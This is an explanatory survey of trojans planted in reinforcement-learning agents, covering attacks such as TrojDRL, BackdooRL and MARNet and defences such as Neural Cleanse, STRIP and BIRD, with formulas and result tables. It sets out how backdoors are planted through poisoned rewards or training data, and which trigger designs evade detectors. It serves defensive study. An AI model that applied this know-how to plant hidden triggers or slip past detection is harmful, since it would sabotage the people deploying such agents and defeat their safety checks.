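# Detecting and Removing Trojans in Sequential Decision-Making Agents

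## What is a trojaned agent, and what can a defender see?

A trojaned agent is an automated decision-maker that behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger, then takes actions an attacker chose in advance. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a trojan or, more often in paper titles, a backdoor. The agents discussed here are mostly neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the network gets a numerical reward for good results. Such networks play games, and engineers have begun to try them in driving and robotics. Because training is expensive, an organisation may hire someone else to do it or download a finished network, and so have no direct knowledge of what happened during training.

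Trojans first appeared in image classifiers in 2017. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted them in agents that play Atari games. The defender in this literature receives the finished network, called the suspect policy, and has to decide whether it is safe to use.

### One game and its vocabulary

In the Atari game Breakout, a player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. If the ball gets past the paddle, the player loses a life. At each time step, an agent playing the game receives an observation (the picture on the screen) and picks one of four actions. The game then advances one step and returns a reward, such as one point for a broken brick. The agent's policy, written π, is the function from observation to action, here a neural network.

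The state is where the ball and the paddle really are, while the observation is the picture the agent sees. An attacker who adds something to the picture doesn't move the ball, so the next state still depends on the ball's true position and on the action the agent takes in response to the altered picture.

The agent's aim over a whole game is its return, the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

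$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

In Breakout, the ball takes roughly 20 steps to return to the paddle after a hit. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a brick that breaks 20 steps from now is worth 0.82 of a point today. If γ is 0.9, it is worth only 0.12, so the agent has little reason to plan beyond the current bounce.

A value function is a learned estimate of future return. V(s) estimates the return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) estimates the return if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. V is high when the ball drops straight towards the paddle and low when it drops into the far corner, where no action can save the life. Many training methods learn the value function as a second network alongside the policy and use it to judge whether an action turned out better than expected.

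### A switch between two policies

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, define a trojaned policy as a switch, and Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, take over the definition for their defence:

$$\pi_{\text{trojan}}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{win}}(s), & \text{without the trigger} \\ \pi_{\text{fail}}(s), & \text{with the trigger} \end{cases}$$

Here π_win is an ordinary good policy, and π_fail is one that loses, ideally fast. Which line applies depends only on the current observation when the trigger is a mark on the screen. When the trigger is something an opponent did earlier, it depends on the history of the game, so the network needs memory.

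No line of code in the finished agent corresponds to that brace. Wang and colleagues did write the branch out explicitly at first, but anyone who inspected the program would have found it, so they trained a single network to imitate the two-part agent. The switch therefore holds only approximately. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, put this into their notation. If f_δ(x) is observation x with the trigger applied, then

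$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x))$$

where bd marks the trojaned policy, cl a clean one and tar the behaviour the attacker wants. How rough the first approximation can be shows in one of Wang and colleagues' own games, a sumo match between simulated humanoids: their trojaned agent won 28.1% of matches with no trigger in sight, against 35.5% for a normal agent.

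Kiourti and colleagues give three conditions that distinguish a trojan from a bad reaction to an odd input. Let R(π, E) be the expected return of policy π in environment E. Let π* be a normally trained policy, π̃ the trojaned policy, and Ẽ the environment E with the trigger added.

$$|R(\pi^*, E) - R(\tilde\pi, E)| < \varepsilon_1$$

$$R(\pi^*, E) - R(\tilde\pi, \tilde E) \ \text{is as large as the attacker can make it}$$

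$$|R(\pi^*, E) - R(\pi^*, \tilde E)| < \varepsilon_2$$

The last condition excludes adversarial examples. These are small changes to an input, often invisible to a person, that an attacker computes to make an already trained network go wrong. They require no tampering with the network's training. A trojan's trigger, such as a grey square in the corner of the Breakout screen, should not affect a normally trained policy.

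An agent that was simply trained badly fails the first condition, since its return is also poor in the clean environment. It is harder to classify an agent that plays well but collapses in some rare position it never met in training. Another agent with the same training would probably collapse there too, which would rule the position out as a trigger, but two training runs may have different blind spots. In that case, only the attacker's intent distinguishes a trojan from a blind spot, and measuring returns can't reveal intent. The defender also has neither π* nor Ẽ, so the conditions define a trojan but don't provide a test for one.

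An attacker needs control over some part of training to plant a trojan. Kiourti and colleagues distinguish a strong attacker, such as a cloud provider that runs the whole process, from a weak one who only supplies a tampered training environment and cannot change the agent's actions. Either can occasionally show the trigger during training and reward harmful behaviour when the trigger is present. The agent learns to respond to the trigger with one fixed action in a targeted attack, or with random actions in an untargeted one. Tampering with 0.025% of the training data was enough for the targeted attacks. Chen, Guo and colleagues point out in *BIRD* that the value function learns from the same altered rewards, so it assigns high values to the harmful actions in triggered observations even though those actions ruin the real return. Their defence starts from this mismatch. Other attacks leave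 the rewards alone and train the network to imitate recorded games, some of which contain the trigger followed by a collapse in play.

### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest kind is the observation-patch trigger, a fixed change to what the agent observes. With a mask λ that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern Δ, each pixel of the triggered observation is

$$\tilde s_{ij} = (1 - \lambda_{ij})\, s_{ij} + \lambda_{ij}\, \Delta_{ij}$$

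A sequential trigger is spread over several time steps. Yu and colleagues tested one in which a patch appears in each corner of the screen in clockwise order over four consecutive steps, and the harmful actions begin only after the fourth. A defender who looks at frames one at a time has much less evidence of this kind of trigger.

Patch triggers require the attacker to alter the agent's observations directly, which is unrealistic in many settings. Wang and colleagues give the example of traffic, where an attacker can drive a car into view of another car's camera but cannot make a landmark disappear. An opponent-action trigger is a sequence of movements by another agent, so the attacker only needs to act within the environment, as the driver does. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to cooperative teams. It puts a trojan in a single team member, triggered by a pattern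 of behaviour over time, and uses that member to sabotage the rest of the team.

An in-distribution trigger is one that the environment could produce on its own. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a Bentham's Gaze blog post by the developers of one defence, gives two examples. In Breakout, the trigger is a missing tile in the middle of the wall. This happens in every game, so it doesn't look wrong to an observer the way a grey square of three by three pixels would. In a grid world where the agent must get past randomly placed rivers of lava, the trigger is two rivers that cross to form a plus sign, and the agent walks into the lava when it sees them.

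These labels overlap. An opponent standing still for ten steps is a sequential, opponent-made trigger, and it is also close to in-distribution because a harmless opponent might stand still for a moment. Wang and colleagues chose this trigger because it differs enough from normal play for the network to learn it but doesn't look suspicious to a human spectator.

### Three attacks as test cases

Most defences for reinforcement learning agents prove themselves, or fail to, on the same three attacks.

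TrojDRL, from Kiourti and colleagues, trojans agents that play single-player Atari games, using a three-by-three-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen as the trigger. With the patch present, the targeted agents chose the attacker's action 99% to 100% of the time. In Breakout, the trojaned agents lost a life after an average of 20 to 26 consecutive triggered steps, about the time of one bounce, while a normal agent shown the same patch lasted 723 steps. Without the patch, the trojaned agents lasted 621 to 741 steps and the normal agent 613. Those figures are indistinguishable because their standard deviations are several hundred steps.

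BackdooRL, an attack by Wang and colleagues, targets agents in two-player games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where humanoid or four-legged bodies race, block or wrestle each other. The opponent triggers the backdoor by standing still for a few steps, and the victim then switches to behaviour trained to lose. It has to lose quickly because its memory of the trigger fades, so Wang and colleagues trained the losing part of the policy with a penalty for every step that passed. This cut the time to failure by 12% to 51% compared with an agent that does nothing. Across four games the victim's winning rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points. In the humanoid race it fell because more games were tied, not because the victim lost more often. With the trigger, 69.3% of games ended in a tie, and the victim won only 9.9% and lost 20.8%, down from 52.2%. Longer triggers do more damage. In the race between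 four-legged bodies, the victim won 40.9% of games after a five-step trigger but only 5.0% after a hundred-step one, even though an opponent who stands still for a hundred steps of a race should be easy to beat.

The third attack, MARNet (Yanjiao Chen, Zhicong Zheng and Xueluan Gong, 2022), targets cooperative teams. The usual test bed is small battles from the strategy game StarCraft, with teams trained by one of two standard algorithms, QMIX or COMA. The trigger is a particular texture in the observations. When it appears, the trojaned agents act abnormally, coordination breaks down and the team loses.

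Chen et al. and Yu et al. each trained their own trojaned agents for all three attacks before testing defences, so their undefended results can be compared. In both columns, the first figure is performance without the trigger and the second is performance with it.

| Attack and game | Measure | Chen and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL (untargeted), Breakout | score | 298 → 8 | 445 → 213 |
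| TrojDRL (untargeted), Space Invaders | score | 610 → 19 | 722 → 357 |
| TrojDRL (untargeted), Seaquest | score | 1,719 → 146 | 1,663 → 717 |
| BackdooRL, You Shall Not Pass | wins | 52.8% → 16.5% | 48.7% → 18.3% |
| BackdooRL, Sumo (humanoids) | wins | 28.9% → 11.2% | 33.0% → 15.9% |
| BackdooRL, Run to Goal (four-legged) | wins | 49.7% → 22.5% | 49.9% → 18.8% |
| MARNet, QMIX team | wins | 74.4% → 6.5% | 99.1% → 21.9% |
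| MARNet, COMA team | wins | 93.0% → 1.3% | 95.1% → 35.7% |

The BackdooRL figures agree well across papers, but the others do not. A trojan that cuts the Breakout score to 8 and one that cuts it to 213 are both called TrojDRL, though a defence has much less to repair in the second case. It is therefore safer to compare two defences within one paper than across papers. For the patch attacks, the score with the trigger present is also close to a worst case. Chen and colleagues, for instance, add the trigger to every observation, while a real attacker might show it only briefly.

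### What the defender has to work with

At a minimum, a defender can run the suspect policy and watch what happens. Guo and colleagues assume little more than that. Their defender controls the agent, has its environment and can see the rewards, but knows nothing about the training and has no value function. A defender who also has the weights can trace which parts of an observation drive an action, record the activity of single neurons, and retrain the network. Chen and colleagues assume the defender has the weights, the value function, a clean environment, and enough computing power to test or adjust a policy but not to train a new one from scratch. The value function is the least safe of these assumptions because it comes from the same supplier as the policy, and Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies a clean value function with a trojaned policy.

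Nearly everyone assumes that defenders have a clean environment, but the trigger never appears in it. Defenders do better with a simulator they can reset, because they can restart the same game from the same random seed and change only one thing. Guo and colleagues rely on this when they run their search under many fixed seeds. This would be hard to do with a physical robot.

Some detectors need triggered episodes, which are recordings of the agent with the trigger present. The Bentham's Gaze post compared neural activity in 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes before setting its detector's limits. A defender who has such recordings already knows the trigger or has already caught an attack. Such results are good evidence that neural activity differs between triggered and normal behaviour, but weaker evidence that a defender could have spotted the difference without such recordings.

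A trusted reference policy, the π* of the definition above, would make the defender's job much easier, but a defender who had one that played equally well could just use it instead. One more modest substitute, used by Yu and colleagues, is the average probability of each action in clean runs and how much that probability varies.

### Four tasks and how to score them

Defences aim to do one or more of four things. Judging a model means deciding, before deployment, whether the suspect policy contains a trojan. Flagging a step means recognising, while the agent runs, that a trigger is active. Sanitising means altering observations or actions at run time so that the trigger has no effect, without changing the weights. Repair means changing the weights to remove the trojan. Chen and colleagues judge and repair, while Yu and colleagues flag and sanitise.

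Papers usually score the first two tasks by F1 or AUROC. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of trojaned cases that raise an alarm). In terms of true positives TP, false positives FP and false negatives FN,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Chen and colleagues compute the F1 score over ten policies per game, five trojaned and five clean. With so few policies, one mistake changes the score noticeably. Wrongly flagging one clean policy gives 0.909, the score they report for the Atari game Qbert, and missing one trojaned policy gives 0.889. A detector that calls all ten policies trojaned scores 0.667, so a score near that is a poor result on this test.

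F1 also depends on how common the trojaned cases are. A detector that catches 95% of triggered steps and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal ones has an F1 of 0.95 if half the steps in the test are triggered. If one step in a hundred is triggered, about five in six of its alarms are false and its F1 drops to about 0.28. The second mixture is more realistic for flagging steps.

AUROC avoids this problem because it does not depend on the mixture or on the defender's alarm threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random trojaned case higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, it does not show how the detector performs at the low false-alarm rates that a running system needs. In You Shall Not Pass, a cut-down version of Yu and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.84 but caught only 52% of the triggered cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The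 full version, with an AUROC of 0.98, caught 92%.

Evaluating sanitising and repair requires two measurements. The triggered return, which the policy earns with the trigger present, should rise, while the clean return, which it earns without the trigger, should stay the same. Both are needed because a defence can preserve the clean return by doing nothing, and it can close the gap between the two by making the agent play badly all the time. Yu and colleagues summarise the triggered return as a mitigation rate, the share of lost performance that the defence recovers. A rate of 1 is full recovery, and values slightly above 1 occur when the defended agent happens to play better than it did before encountering a trigger.

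## Why are trojans harder to find in an agent than in an image classifier?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In the usual attack, a trojaned classifier returns the attacker's label whenever the trigger is in the picture, whatever else the picture shows. The best-known defences for classifiers depend on this consistent response. A trojaned policy often doesn't respond so consistently, and three research groups have measured how the same defences perform on agents.

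### Two defences built for classifiers

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, try to reconstruct the trigger. (They are a different team from the one behind BACKDOORL.) Their method takes each label y in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier f return y for every image in a clean set. With a mask λ and a pattern Δ, as in the patch formula above, the search minimises

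$$\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,\Delta),\ y\big) + c\,\lVert\lambda\rVert_1$$

The loss ℓ is small when a patched image gets the label y. The second term sums the mask's values, so larger patches get a larger penalty, and the constant c sets the weight of this penalty.

A trojan acts as a shortcut to its target label, so the patch for that label should be unusually small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes a test for this outlier. The defender computes the median patch size over all labels and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The anomaly index is the distance of the smallest patch size from the median, divided by the MAD. Implementations often multiply the MAD by 1.4826 first to make it comparable to a standard deviation.

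Suppose the patches for ten labels have sizes 15, 82, 88, 93, 97, 101, 104, 110, 115 and 124. The median is 99 and the MAD is 11, so the index for the smallest patch is 84 / (1.4826 × 11), or about 5. The usual threshold is 2, according to *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023).

Neural Cleanse has weaknesses even on classifiers. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the method can find a highly effective patch for any class, trojaned or not. In one case, the patch for "airplane" looked like an airplane. The method also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) describes a trojan that made the model assign label 7 to images from only one class. Neural Cleanse flagged labels 0, 1 and 2 instead.

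*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input as it arrives, without reconstructing the trigger. It blends copies of the input with randomly chosen clean images and runs the blends through the classifier. In one example, the input is a handwritten 8 and the other images are a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. If the 8 is clean, the classifier's predictions vary. If it carries the trigger, a small square in the corner, the prediction is 7 every time, because the square survives the blending and overrides the rest of the image. The defender measures the spread of the predictions by their entropy, which is close to zero when they are constant and confident, and flags any input whose entropy is too low. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall.

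### What changes when the output is an action

To run Neural Cleanse on a policy, Chen and colleagues collected states and actions from the policy and treated each possible action as a label. That makes sense for a targeted attack, but an untargeted attack has no single action for the search to target. In the MuJoCo games, the possible actions can't be listed because each one is a set of continuous joint controls.

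The outlier test is also weaker for an agent. Breakout has four actions, so the defender has only four patch sizes for judging what is normal. Suppose a clean policy gives sizes of 60, 95, 100 and 105. The median is 97.5 and the MAD is 5, so the smallest patch has an index of about 5 and the test flags a harmless policy. Uneven sizes like these are plausible, since a small patch can trigger some actions without a trojan. A few bright pixels that resemble a ball near the left edge could well send the paddle left, much as a picture of an airplane produces the label "airplane".

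A single wrong label from an image classifier is already an error, and the defender can detect it by comparing it with the right label. A single move in a game usually has no right answer, and a bad one may do no harm. In Breakout, for example, the paddle can wander for several steps while the ball is on its way up and still get back in time. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), a paper on flagging triggered steps, found that trojaned agents typically needed at least 7 consecutive malicious steps to fail in Atari games and at least 10 in MuJoCo. So if a candidate patch changes only an occasional move, the defender still can't tell whether it is a trigger or a harmless distraction.

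An image classifier's output doesn't affect which image it sees next, so a defender can test every candidate trigger on one fixed set of images. Because an agent's actions change what it observes next, recordings of clean play omit most of the states that a triggered agent reaches. To measure how a candidate trigger affects the return, the defender has to run new episodes with the trigger in place. These episodes can be long. Yu and colleagues set a limit of 2,000 steps per episode when they timed defences.

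Neural Cleanse also relies on gradients to improve its patch. These show how a small change to each pixel would affect the chance of the target label. The defender can compute gradients through the network, but usually not through the game, which returns only a new frame and a reward. When a patch's effects pass through the game, the defender has to search by trial and error.

### Which step did the damage?

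When a trojaned agent loses, the cause may lie many steps earlier in the episode. Reinforcement learning researchers call tracing this cause credit assignment. Guo and colleagues compared the accumulated rewards of triggered and normal agents in two-player games. The difference was hard to see at the first step but much clearer after about 40 steps, so their search includes a waiting period.

Suppose a defender controls the opponent and tries a sequence of 25 moves, and the suspect agent falls over 40 steps after the last of them. Rewarding each move for what happens in the same step is useless, because the suspect hasn't fallen yet. The defender can instead give each move a discounted reward for the eventual fall. At γ = 0.995, the value Guo and colleagues used, the last move gets 82% of the full reward and the first gets 73%. The other 23 get amounts in between, including any that had nothing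 to do with the trigger. A lower γ is worse because it can leave almost no signal. At 0.9, the last move gets about 1.5% and the first about 0.1%.

To find out which moves mattered, the search has to compare many episodes that differ in individual moves. Episodes also differ by chance, which makes the comparison less reliable because the agent might have fallen anyway. A fixed patch is easier to search for because the defender can put it in every observation and compare the returns of whole episodes, without working out which step was responsible.

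### Triggers that random play almost never hits

Imagine a game in which the opponent has four possible actions, and a trojan that activates only if the opponent's first ten moves match a secret sequence exactly. There are

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

possible sequences, so an opponent that moves at random hits the trigger about once in a million episodes. Even after 1,048,576 random episodes, the chance of having missed it every time is about 37%.

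The rare episode that hits the trigger would also be hard to notice. If the agent fails in 5% of ordinary episodes, those million episodes contain about 52,000 ordinary failures for each triggered one. But Yu and colleagues' trojaned agents failed to win about half their games of You Shall Not Pass with no trigger present, and that rate would raise the number of ordinary failures to more than 500,000.

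Finding the trigger is even harder if an almost correct sequence of moves has no effect. The agent then responds to nine correct moves out of ten just as it would to none, so a search that relies on small improvements has nothing to guide it.

Real triggers are less sparse than this for two reasons. First, if the sequence counts wherever it occurs, a 200-step episode has 191 possible starting points, and random play hits the trigger roughly once in 5,500 episodes. There would still be about 275 ordinary failures for each triggered one. Second, and more importantly, trojans in trained networks rarely require an exact match. Guo and colleagues found sequences that looked different from the attacker's but still activated the trojan. In humanoid sumo, even the moves of an untrained search policy could activate it. The million-to-one figure is therefore close to a worst case, and an attacker who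 wants to approach it has to train the network not to respond to similar sequences.

### How large is the search?

Guo and Huang's Atari agents take frames of 84 × 84 pixels. A 3 × 3 patch can occupy 82 × 82 = 6,724 positions in a frame. If its pixels can only be black or white, there are 512 patterns for each position, or about 3.4 million possible patches. A computer could try each of them on a batch of recorded frames.

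A trigger of 25 steps by a humanoid opponent with 17 joint controls, the default in Guo and colleagues' tests, consists of 25 × 17 = 425 continuous values. Even if each control had only two settings, there would be 2^425 possible sequences, or about 10^128. The defender would also have to guess the trigger's length.

The number of values in a trigger doesn't always show how hard it is to find, though. Neural Cleanse gives every pixel a mask value and a pattern value, so on an 84 × 84 frame it adjusts 14,112 numbers, far more than 425. It can do this because gradients show how to change all of them at once. The 425 joint settings affect the suspect agent only through the physics of the game, and the feedback is mostly whether the agent falls over some time later. Although the number of possible sequences is enormous, an attacker may also choose a very simple one, such as standing still, which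 a defender could guess without any search.

### How the defences did on policies

Chen and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse and Pixel, a later trigger-reconstruction method for classifiers, on untargeted patch attacks in Atari games and on the attacks against cooperative teams. Both methods detected trojaned policies poorly in both settings. Neither could be used on the games in which an opponent's movements are the trigger.

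Chen and colleagues also took the triggers that their own search had restored and judged the policies by trigger size, as Neural Cleanse does. Their own test instead measures how far the trigger lowers the return. Switching from return to size lowered the F1 score from 0.909 to 0.571 in Qbert, from 1.000 to 0.347 for the COMA team, and from 0.667 to 0.263 in You Shall Not Pass. Both tests used the same restored triggers, so Neural Cleanse's outlier test must be at fault as well as its search. Chen and colleagues point out that meaningless noise and adversarial examples can also be small.

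The direction of the size result is believable, but the exact gap is not very reliable. Chen and colleagues write that they tuned the size threshold and reported the best result, yet all three scores are below the 0.667 that comes from flagging every policy. No single count over five trojaned and five clean policies can produce 0.347 or 0.263, so those two scores are presumably averages of some kind.

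Yu and colleagues measured how well agents played with each defence in place. They also tested STRIP and FeatureRE, which reconstructs a trigger from its traces in the network's internal features as well as in the pixels. Each cell below again gives performance without the trigger, then with it. The undefended Atari scores match those of their strong targeted attack, so they are lower than the untargeted scores in the earlier table.

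| Game | No defence | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score | 445 → 33 | 253 → 23 | 450 → 31 | 477 → 445 |
| Space Invaders, score | 722 → 114 | 318 → 397 | 742 → 510 | 707 → 796 |
| Pong, score | 16.9 → 2.1 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 7.3 → 4.9 | 15.2 → 15.6 |
| QMIX team, wins | 99.1% → 21.9% | 98.8% → 25.9% | 98.8% → 33.2% | 87.1% → 85.3% |
| COMA team, wins | 95.1% → 35.7% | 96.1% → 21.6% | 95.7% → 24.7% | 79.3% → 71.3% |

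Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did not help in Breakout and helped only partly in Space Invaders, where Neural Cleanse also cut the agent's clean score by more than half. Yu and colleagues attribute these results to inaccurate trigger reconstruction. The scores are consistent with this explanation, because retraining the Breakout agent without a reconstructed trigger brought its triggered score to 309.

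STRIP restored nearly all the lost performance in the three Atari games. Scores in these games vary a lot, but the rise from 33 to 445 in triggered Breakout is far too large to be noise, even with a standard deviation of 161 for STRIP. In the team games, STRIP recovered most of the wins but lowered the win rate by 12 to 16 percentage points when no trigger was present. STRIP only raises alarms, so these results also depend on what the agent does after an alarm.

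Guo and Huang's results agree. They tested how well each method picked out triggered steps in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, again under a targeted attack. STRIP had an average AUROC of 0.900, Guo and Huang's own method 0.856, and Neural Cleanse 0.714.

STRIP works here because a targeted patch attack on an Atari agent is close to an image classification problem. The observation is an image, there are few possible actions, and the patch forces one action regardless of the rest of the screen. If a defender blends a screen containing the patch with other frames, the agent keeps choosing the same action. The defender doesn't need to search for the trigger, and delayed losses don't matter because the check takes place within a single time step.

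Those advantages disappear under other attacks. In an untargeted attack, the triggered agent acts randomly, so low entropy is probably the wrong sign to look for. When the trigger is a sequence of movements, no single observation contains it, and blending two body positions may produce an impossible one. STRIP also requires the probability of each action, which a supplier may not reveal.

When Guo and Huang wrote the trojan as an explicit rule outside the trained network, STRIP's average AUROC fell to 0.482, about chance. They argue that defences fail in such cases because there is nothing learned for them to exploit. STRIP may have failed for a simpler reason. It blends inputs, which alters the trigger patch, so a rule that requires an exact match would no longer fire, whereas a trained network still responds to a faded trigger.

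Even where STRIP works well, it can only flag a trigger that is present. A defender judging the suspect policy in a clean environment before deployment still has to search for the trigger or find some other sign of the trojan.

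## How can a hidden trigger be reconstructed from an agent?

Before deployment, a defender has no triggered behaviour to study, so in *BIRD*, Chen and colleagues look for the trigger in the agent's networks, using a clean environment and the value function that comes with the policy. In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) start after the agent has failed in an environment where the attacker may be active, and work backwards from recordings of those failures.

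### What false rewards do to the value function

Suppose the attacker of a Breakout agent adds a false reward of 1 for each "move left" while a patch is on the screen, and keeps the patch there for 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, the false rewards are worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{19} 0.99^t = \frac{1 - 0.99^{20}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 18.2$$

The value network learns from true and false rewards together, so its estimate for "left" on a patched screen rises by about 18 points. The attacker then hands over the finished networks, and the false rewards stop. The agent still moves left when the patch appears, and misses the ball. But the value network still predicts the extra 18 points, because nobody has corrected it.

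A normally trained value network gives high estimates to moves that led to high rewards during training. BIRD looks for exceptions to this pattern. It searches for a change to the observation that raises the predicted return, then makes the same change in the actual game and measures whether the actual return falls.

### Searching for a patch that raises the estimate

Let Δ be an array with one number for each pixel of the observation. In its simplest form, the search is

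$$\max_\Delta \sum_s \rho^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\, Q(s+\Delta, a)$$

Here ρ^π(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted. The policy picks its action from the altered observation, and the value network predicts that action's return from the same observation. The expression is therefore the average predicted return when Δ alters every observation.

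This score avoids much of the credit-assignment problem. If a triggered move causes the agent to lose a life 20 steps later, the search doesn't need to run until the loss, because Q already predicts the return for the rest of the episode. This prediction is badly wrong for a trojaned policy, but the search looks for that error.

Many meaningless patterns could also raise the estimate, so Chen and colleagues add two penalties. The size penalty, R₁(Δ) = ‖Δ‖₁, adds up the sizes of all the changes. The smoothness penalty compares each pixel with its neighbours:

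$$R_2(\Delta) = \sum_{i,j} (\Delta_{i+1,j} - \Delta_{i,j})^2 + \sum_{i,j} (\Delta_{i,j+1} - \Delta_{i,j})^2$$

If each changed pixel changes by 1, a 3 × 3 square in the corner of the frame and nine single pixels scattered across the frame both have a size penalty of 9. The square has a smoothness penalty of 6, while the scattered pixels have one of 36 because each differs from all four of its neighbours. The search therefore favours solid patches, which existing attacks use because they are easy to place in the physical world. A sparse trigger would be harder for the search to find.

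Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so each entry of Δ must lie between −1 and 1. BIRD keeps it in that range by drawing a number p for each pixel from a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1, and setting Δ = 2p − 1. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β. Chen and colleagues fix α and write β = α + e, so that the search has to choose only e. On an 84 × 84 frame, this leaves 7,056 unknowns instead of 14,112. The mean of the distribution is α/(α + β), so the average change to a pixel is

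$$\bar\Delta = \frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + e} - 1 = \frac{-e}{2\alpha + e}$$

At e = 0, the average change is zero. If α is 1, e = 8 darkens the pixel by 0.8 and e = −0.9 brightens it by about 0.82. BIRD uses the average change as the restored trigger because it is less noisy than any single draw.

A separate network with weights θ computes e from the current state. In principle, the restored trigger can therefore change its position or shape during a game. For a trigger that never moves, the network can learn to give the same output in every state. With the penalties included, the full objective is

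$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\, \mathbb{E}_{p \sim B_s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\, Q(s+\Delta, a) - \lambda_1 R_1(\Delta) - \lambda_2 R_2(\Delta)\Big]$$

where B_s is the joint Beta distribution for state s, Δ = 2p − 1, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty.

To maximise J, Chen and colleagues use REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method. It draws a batch of patches, scores each one by the expression in square brackets, and makes high-scoring patches more likely in the next batch:

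$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{score} \times \nabla_\theta \log B_s(p)\big]$$

Chen and colleagues use the value network only for scoring. They avoid its gradients, though these would be easy to compute, because a search that used them could find an adversarial example for the value network, a pattern that inflates the estimate without changing how the agent plays. Sampling is less likely to find such patterns but can't rule them out, because the score still depends on how the value network rates an altered picture. The defender has to filter out any that remain by playing the actual game.

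### From restored trigger to verdict

The verdict doesn't use the value network at all. The defender plays K games with the suspect policy as it is, then K more with the restored trigger in every observation, and compares the average returns:

$$\phi = \frac{\bar\eta(\pi, \Delta) - \bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{\max}}$$

The normaliser η_max is the environment's maximum difference in return. BIRD flags the policy if φ is −0.9 or lower. Chen and colleagues expect a clean policy to score about zero or higher, because a change that raises an accurate estimate should either lead to better moves or have little effect. This argument is weaker for observations unlike any in training, because even a clean value network may be inaccurate on them.

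In an invented game with η_max = 300, a trojaned policy whose return falls from 298 to 12 gets φ = −286/300, or about −0.95, and BIRD flags it. A mediocre trojaned policy that loses its entire return of 200 gets only −0.67 and passes. If returns can't go below zero, BIRD can't flag any policy that earns less than 270 in clean play. Chen and colleagues chose the strict threshold to avoid false alarms, since a defender may have no clean policies for calibration. They assume that every policy is nearly optimal and recommend a different threshold for weaker ones.

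In a two-player game, even an excellent policy may win only half its matches, because the opponent is excellent too. Chen and colleagues' trojaned agents won 52.8% of their clean matches in You Shall Not Pass, and the attacker's trigger cut that to 16.5%. If the return is the winning rate and η_max is 1, this gives φ = −0.36. Even a restored trigger that made the agent lose every match would reach only −0.53. To flag that agent at a threshold of −0.9, the defender would need an η_max of 0.59 or less, so the same threshold can be lenient or impossible to meet depending on the normaliser.

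### How often BIRD was right

Chen and colleagues tested BIRD in nine scenarios: untargeted patch attacks on four Atari games, attacks on two cooperative teams, and three two-player games with an opponent-action trigger. Each scenario had five trojaned and five clean policies. BIRD's F1 score was 1.000 in Space Invaders and for the COMA team, 0.909 in Qbert and 0.667 in You Shall Not Pass. In the comparison with Neural Cleanse, judging the same triggers by patch size gave far lower scores for the COMA team and in Qbert and You Shall Not Pass.

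The score of 0.667 is no better than flagging all ten policies would give. If it comes from a single count, BIRD misjudged at least three of the ten, because 0.667 requires catching five trojans with five false alarms, four with three, or three with one. The attack method may explain the low score. BackdooRL trains its victim to imitate recorded games, without false rewards, so there is no obvious reason for the value function to overrate the harmful actions.

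Chen and colleagues also changed the attack on Space Invaders in six ways, training five new trojaned policies each time. The right-hand column converts each F1 score to the number of errors among the ten policies.

| Trigger and poisoning rate | F1 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 square, 10% (default) | 1.000 | none |
| Circle | 0.909 | one false alarm |
| Triangle | 1.000 | none |
| 5 × 5 square | 0.833 | two false alarms |
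| 7 × 7 square | 0.889 | one trojan missed |
| Poisoning rate of 20% | 1.000 | none |
| Poisoning rate of 40% | 0.889 | one trojan missed |

BIRD still worked reasonably well after these changes, but its false alarms were inconsistent. It flagged none of the five clean policies in the default test, but two of the same five in the 5 × 5 test. BIRD tests each policy separately, so changing the attack can't affect its result on a clean policy. The most likely explanation is chance, because the search draws patches at random and a second run on the same policy can end with a different patch. If so, a defender should run BIRD several times before acting on its result.

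There is less evidence on trigger location. Chen and colleagues tried to train a trojan whose trigger changed place and shape from state to state, but the attack barely worked. The trigger lowered the average Space Invaders score from 580 to 510 in the untargeted version and to 445 in the targeted one. BIRD's state-dependent patches are meant for such triggers, but this attack was too weak to test them well.

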